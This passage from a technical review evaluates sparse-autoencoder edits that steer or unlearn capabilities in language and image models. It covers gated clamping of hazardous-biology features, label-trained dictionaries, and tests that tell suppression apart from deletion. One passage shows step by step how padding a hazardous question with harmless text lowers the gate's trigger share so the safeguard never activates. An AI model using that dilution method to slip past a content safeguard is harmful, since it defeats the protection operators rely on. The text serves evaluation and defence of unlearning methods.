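Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast gave the correct sign 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was less useful for predicting the size of an effect, which depended mostly on which behaviour was affected. A better way to identify the largest effects was to rank behaviours by how much other steering directions had changed them, but that requires earlier steering experiments on the same model. The forecast can therefore be used to choose which retained behaviours to test first, but not to predict how large the damage will be.

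### Screening features before an edit

Exposure on the retain set is the most useful quantity to measure first. If a feature never fires during a question or the original model's answer, zero-ablating it can't change that answer, apart from the small run-to-run differences mentioned earlier. If it fires in only 6 of 300 retained questions, at most six answers can change, so accuracy can fall by at most 2 percentage points. The same limit applies to removing several features at once if the auditor counts every question in which any of them fires. It doesn't apply to edits that act where the features are inactive.

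High exposure does not set a comparable lower limit on damage. Activation strength, nearby directions and the direct output effect can help the auditor choose between features, but only modestly. Duan used these statistics to sort unseen features into groups with low and high predicted side effects, then steered with both groups on new text. Relative to the effect on the output, steering with the low-risk group changed 26% fewer later features in Llama 3.1 8B and 13% fewer in GPT-2 small. The difference was only about 4% in Gemma 2 2B, and it was not statistically significant in Pythia-70M. The advantage was no longer significant in GPT-2 small when Duan doubled the edit strength, or in Llama with the larger dictionary.

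Screening also can't cover features that the dictionary lacks. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features whose frequencies ranged from about three in a million to 6%. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and almost all of those recovered were among the most frequent. The fourth design recovered 43%. Real models may differ, but a rare property that a retained task needs could be missing from the dictionary and still lie partly along an edited direction. The frequency counts would give no sign of this, so the auditor would have to test the task to find the damage.

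Measuring the damage per firing requires running the edited model, but random text is an inefficient way to do this for rare features. Farrell and colleagues measured added loss on 50,000 tokens. A feature that fires independently on one token in 100,000 has about a 61% chance of never firing in such a sample, in which case the measured damage would be exactly zero. It is better to count firings in a much larger body of text with the original model, then run the edited model only on passages where the feature fires, continuing to the end of each passage to include later effects. Multiplying the damage per firing by how often the feature fires gives the overall average damage. Reporting the damage per firing separately for each retained task shows where the harm is concentrated.

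## Narrower edits, and whether they still remove the capability

Screening lowers the risk of damage, but some edits will still fail the audit. The simplest remedy is to weaken the edit, although this usually weakens its effect on the target too. Researchers have also tried applying edits to fewer inputs and training dictionaries that separate the target from related concepts. These remedies can produce very good retain scores, but sometimes the edit only hides the capability instead of removing it.

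### How damage grows with strength

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, strengthened a feature instead of removing one. They clamped a feature linked to refusal to a high value in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to make it refuse more unsafe requests. It did, but it also refused more harmless ones, and its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning fell even though it never refused a test question. Steering with an unrelated feature caused similar losses, so much of the harm probably came from pushing the activations so far, regardless of direction.

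In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) compared feature steering with asking for a behaviour in the prompt. They used Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that takes a description of a behaviour and picks SAE features and strengths to produce it. They tested 14 behaviours, such as being humorous or concise, on two Llama models answering 171 MMLU questions. Another language model scored how well each answer showed the behaviour and, on a scale from 1 to 5, how coherent it was.

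| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No instruction | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| | Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No instruction | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| | Both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

The averages combine very different results for different behaviours. In the smaller model, steering towards concise answers left accuracy at 60.8%, while steering towards educational ones lowered it to 24.7%, about the level of guessing. Some of these losses may be formatting failures, because Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag.

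The methods also changed behaviour by different amounts. In the larger model, the prompt barely changed the behaviour score, so it may have preserved accuracy partly because its effect was so small. The smaller model gives better evidence against using steering alone, because adding the prompt to Auto Steer increased the behaviour and reduced the loss of accuracy.

Comparing methods over a range of strengths avoids this problem. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods this way, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. They measured how clearly each answer expressed a chosen concept, along with side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusal. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. No activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did without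 causing more side effects overall.

Steering can still be useful when a prompt isn't strong enough. In the larger model, one method that learns a direction and adjusts its strength at each token raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, but worsened the normalised side-effect measures by an average of 0.12. When Yang and colleagues used prompts unlike those in training, the intended effect often persisted but the side effects tended to get worse, so an auditor should also test a chosen strength on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. These experiments added concepts to a model's answers, so they don't show whether a prompt could replace an edit meant to remove a concept.

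A single score for retention and removal can favor a more damaging edit. Khoriaty and colleagues multiply the share of accuracy an edit keeps on the retained questions by the share it removes on the hazardous ones, counting only accuracy above guessing. Their strongest clamp kept about 88% and removed about 94%, for a score of 0.82. RMU kept all of the retained accuracy and removed 81% of the hazardous accuracy, for a score of 0.81. The clamp ranks higher even though it did more damage on the retained questions.

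### Dynamic SAE Guardrails

A researcher can keep an edit strong but apply it to fewer inputs, instead of weakening it everywhere. Muhamed and colleagues do this for hazardous biology with Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG).

1. Score every feature by its average squared activation, once on papers about dangerous biology and once on Wikipedia text. Keep the 5% of features with the highest ratio of the first score to the second, and from these select the ones with the highest biology scores. Between 10 and 20 features worked well.
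2. For any input, calculate the share of its tokens on which at least one selected feature is active.
3. Calculate this share for each passage in the Wikipedia text, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile.
4. If a new input's share is above the threshold, clamp all the selected features to a large negative value at every token. Otherwise, change nothing.

Suppose the threshold is 10%. If selected features are active on 12 tokens of a 60-token question, the share is 20%, so the gate opens and the clamp applies to all 60 tokens. A history question of the same length with 3 such tokens has a share of 5%, and the model processes it as before. Farrell and colleagues' earlier method would have clamped features on those 3 tokens.

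Muhamed and colleagues justify squaring the activations with a simple model of the output. If the output shifts in proportion to a feature's activation f, then zero-ablating the feature causes a KL divergence of kf², where k depends on how sensitive the output is to that feature. The ratio compares the same feature on two datasets, so k cancels if it is the same on both. The second part of the selection ranks different features against one another, so k doesn't cancel there, and that part can select a strongly active feature that has little effect on the output.

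The formula also describes zero ablation, whereas DSG clamps features to values as low as −500. This changes an inactive feature by 500 and a feature with an activation of 10 by 510, so the squared change is only 4% larger for the active feature. Once the gate is open, the size of the edit therefore hardly depends on how active the features were.

The table compares DSG with the earlier methods in Gemma 2 2B, using questions that passed the 24-order filter.

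| Method | Hazardous biology (WMDP-Bio) | Retained MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% |
| Earlier static clamping | 59.22% | 99.03% |
| RMU | 50.00% | 99.47% |
| DSG | 29.64% | 99.34% |

DSG brought the target score close to the 25% expected from guessing, with the equivalent of two errors on 305 retained questions. As with the static clamp, the high retained accuracy was partly guaranteed because the settings were chosen by their retain score. In a separate comparison, clamping DSG's features beyond −100 without the gate lowered MMLU accuracy, while the gated version stayed above 99%, which is evidence that the gate itself helps.

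### When the gate makes mistakes

The gate limits the damage to inputs that open it. In the earlier formula for average damage, exposure becomes the share of retained inputs that open the gate, and the other term becomes the damage to each of those inputs. DSG keeps the share small, but the damage to each input can be large because the clamp acts on every token once the gate opens. By design, about 5% of the Wikipedia passages used to set the threshold open the gate. The share could be much higher for harmless text about viruses or bacteria, which is likely to activate some of the same features.

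The main test gives little information about such text because it left out a subject obviously related to its target. The retained questions came from the four subjects used to test static clamping, and both errors were again on human aging. When Muhamed and colleagues targeted cybersecurity instead, they replaced the computer science questions with biology, so that test also left out an obviously related subject.

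Another of their experiments makes this weakness clearer. They selected 20 features only by searching feature descriptions for "Biology" and set the threshold at 60% of tokens. This version also outperformed RMU and static clamping on the biology test. A gate built from general biology features might well open on a medical student's questions, but the retained questions could not have detected this.

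Better evidence comes from a test in which the forgotten and retained texts were closely related. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on the Harry Potter books, then tried to remove knowledge of the novels while keeping knowledge from a fan wiki about them. The score on questions about the novels fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while the wiki score rose from 35.3 to 37.1. In a similar test with two sets of BBC news articles, the score fell from 29.5 to 0.4 on the forgotten set and from 26.8 to 25.7 on the retained one.

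A gate can therefore separate closely related texts, at least when the retained text used to set its threshold is close to the target. For hazardous biology, this suggests setting the threshold on ordinary biology textbooks as well as Wikipedia, but that would probably raise the threshold and let more hazardous questions through. Muhamed and colleagues saw this trade-off when they varied the percentile. The clamp missed more hazardous questions above the 95th percentile, and the damage to general knowledge increased below the 90th.

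A hazardous question can also avoid the edit if it comes with enough harmless text. In the earlier example, 12 of the question's 60 tokens activated selected features. If the prompt also contains 180 tokens of harmless text, 6 of which activate those features, the share falls to 18/240, or 7.5%. That is below the 10% threshold, so the model answers without the edit. An auditor should test target questions both alone and inside long documents, and report how often the gate opens on each kind of text.

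### Dictionaries trained to separate classes

Both the static clamp and DSG search for suitable features in an already trained SAE dictionary. If the dictionary mixes the target with something worth keeping, as in absorption, it may contain no suitable feature. Two recent methods use labels while training the SAE to make this mixing less likely.

*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) links each feature to certain classes, with a limit on the total number of links. Training rewards the SAE when the features active on an image are linked to the image's class. If 8 features are active on a photograph of a Siamese cat and 6 of them are linked to that class, the score for the class is 6/8. A feature can be linked to several classes, so the dictionary can still contain shared features, but the links show which features are shared, so an edit can avoid them.

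They trained three versions on the output of CLIP, an image model, for the thousand classes of ImageNet. They then trained a classifier on the reconstructions and weakened features according to how strongly each was associated with a target class. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 2.3, 1.1 and 0.2 percentage points in the three versions, compared with 3.4 to 42.1 points for five of the six existing SAE designs. The sixth lost only 0.1 points, but its targeted edit harmed the target class less than an edit that shuffled the strengths among the same features.

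These comparisons don't hold forgetting constant. Stępień and colleagues report only how much more the target's accuracy fell under the targeted edit than under the shuffled one. The difference was 80 to 82 points with their own dictionaries, so those targeted edits must have removed most of the target. But with an older dictionary, the difference would be zero if both edits removed the class completely.

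The separation also makes the reconstruction worse. A comparable standard SAE explained 97.3% of the variance, while the three new versions explained 93.4%, 91.0% and 86.4%. The version with the smallest retained loss had the worst reconstruction. The reported losses leave out any accuracy the classifier had already lost by learning from reconstructions. Adding the reconstruction error back would protect a real model from this loss, but it could restore information about the target that the dictionary missed.

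The edits also need many features. When Stępień and colleagues removed 20 features per class, the three versions scored only 0.01 to 0.08 on TPP, compared with 0.45 for the standard SAE. With 600 features per class, their scores rose to between 0.47 and 0.52, while the standard SAE's fell to 0.05. TPP is an unreliable way to rank SAEs, but differences this large suggest that the new dictionaries spread the evidence for each class over many features, so editing one or two of them would not remove the class.

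Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) introduced the second method, SAEParate, in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*. They tried to remove specific combinations of object and style, such as cartoon dogs, from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images from text. Removing a general dog feature would also affect dogs in other styles, and removing a cartoon feature would affect other cartoons. SAEParate therefore trains the SAE to give similar activations to images of the same combination and different activations to images of different ones, with extra pressure to separate combinations that share an object or a style. The table compares it with SAeUron, an earlier SAE method that lacks this training.

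| Images | SAeUron | SAEParate |
|---|---|---|
| Target combination (removed) | 63.0% | 94.1% |
| Other objects in the same style (retained) | 17.0% | 93.5% |
| The same object in other styles (retained) | 75.8% | 91.7% |
| Unrelated combinations (retained) | 71.9% | 98.8% |

SAEParate improved both removal and retention here, so a weaker edit can't explain the better retention. When the target was a whole object, such as every dog, removal rose from 78.8% to 95.2% and retention of other objects stayed near 95%, but retention of styles fell from 95.6% to 94.3%. Kim and colleagues found no overlap between the sets of features selected for different objects. As with the circuits discussed earlier, this separation makes shared damage less likely, but the retained outputs still need to be tested.

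Both methods need labels, and nothing in the training objective directly separates the target from an unlabelled property. Kim and colleagues still saw better results on styles absent from the SAE's training, so some of the separation carries over to new concepts. They acknowledge that absorption can still occur and that they have tested the method only on image generation. The published tests of ClasSAE also use image models, and its edits act on the model's final output, so no later layers can spread the damage. It is therefore not yet known whether either method would separate hazardous from ordinary biology in a language model.

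### Suppressing French without removing it

An edit can also get a good retain score because it removes less than intended. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) found that changing one SAE feature in a Gemma model could switch the model's output language with up to 90% success. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (ICML 2026) found that suppressing one French feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French, but it could still understand French, and its general reasoning, measured with MMLU, remained intact.

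This edit worked, and was very narrow, if the aim was to keep French out of the model's answers, but it failed if the aim was to remove the model's knowledge of French. A forget set made up only of prompts to write French would not distinguish these cases, so the auditor also needs to test comprehension, for example by asking questions in English about a French passage.

Language may be an unusually easy case, since a model can understand a text in one language and answer in another. The usual tests for hazardous biology are multiple-choice, so the model has to recognise the right answer but not write it out. DSG's low score on them therefore can't come only from an inability to write about biology. But DSG doesn't change the model's weights, so switching off the clamp restores the original model. Khoriaty and colleagues point out that this is trivial for anyone who has the weights.

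### A forgotten class that remains readable

Changing the weights doesn't guarantee deeper removal. In *UnAct*, Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) removed classes from an 18-layer image classifier by weakening some of its units. On CIFAR-10, their method finds the 1% of units in the last block that respond most strongly to images of the target class and multiplies their incoming and outgoing weights by 0.01. It then measures the responses again and repeats the process, for 20 rounds in all.

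Accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 93.3% to 0%. Accuracy on the other classes was 95.59%, compared with 95.60% for a model retrained without the forgotten class. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the forgotten class also fell to 0%, and accuracy on the other classes was 76.6%, compared with 77.7% after retraining.

Retain scores that were good at first sometimes fell with repeated edits. In a version of the data with 20 classes, retained accuracy averaged 85.1% after the first removal but 70.1% after the fifth. An auditor who used only the first result to approve each removal would miss the accumulated damage.

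Muizz and colleagues also tried a trivial edit that blocked the classifier's output for the target class and changed nothing else. It matched the retrained model's accuracy about as closely as their own method did on CIFAR-10, and more closely on CIFAR-100. Like the digit reader that lost its output for 9, the blocked classifier still contains the features it learned for that class, so an edit can score well on the retain set without removing them. Such an edit may be enough for an owner who only needs the classifier to stop naming the class.

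Muizz and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise the forgotten class from the 512 numbers that feed each edited network's final layer. They scored the probe by how often it ranked an image from that class above an image from another class, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored at least 0.98 after every unlearning method they tested on this network.

The probe also scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on models retrained without the class, so features learned from other classes were enough to pick it out. A successful probe shows that information about a class is available in the activations, but not that it survived from the original training.

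A relearning test gives stronger evidence. Muizz and colleagues fine-tuned the models for ten steps on five images of the forgotten class mixed with images of other classes, then measured accuracy on the forgotten class.

| Dataset | Retrained without the class | Edited with UnAct |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-20 | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.2% | 83.6% |

The retrained models learned almost nothing about the class from five images, so the edited models must have kept much of what they needed to recognise it. Muhamed and colleagues also tested relearning, by fine-tuning on the hazardous biology questions themselves. The model's score rose slowly when they switched DSG on only after the fine-tuning, whereas the score of a model edited with RMU rose quickly. But they had no comparison model that had never learned the biology, so it's hard to tell how much of either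 increase came from recovered knowledge and how much from learning the test answers.

Retraining a large language model for such a comparison is usually too expensive. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) instead proposes testing whether the removed features can be restored inside the edited model, which requires no retraining. If restoring them brings the behaviour back, the rest of the network can still use them, and the edit has suppressed the capability rather than deleted it.
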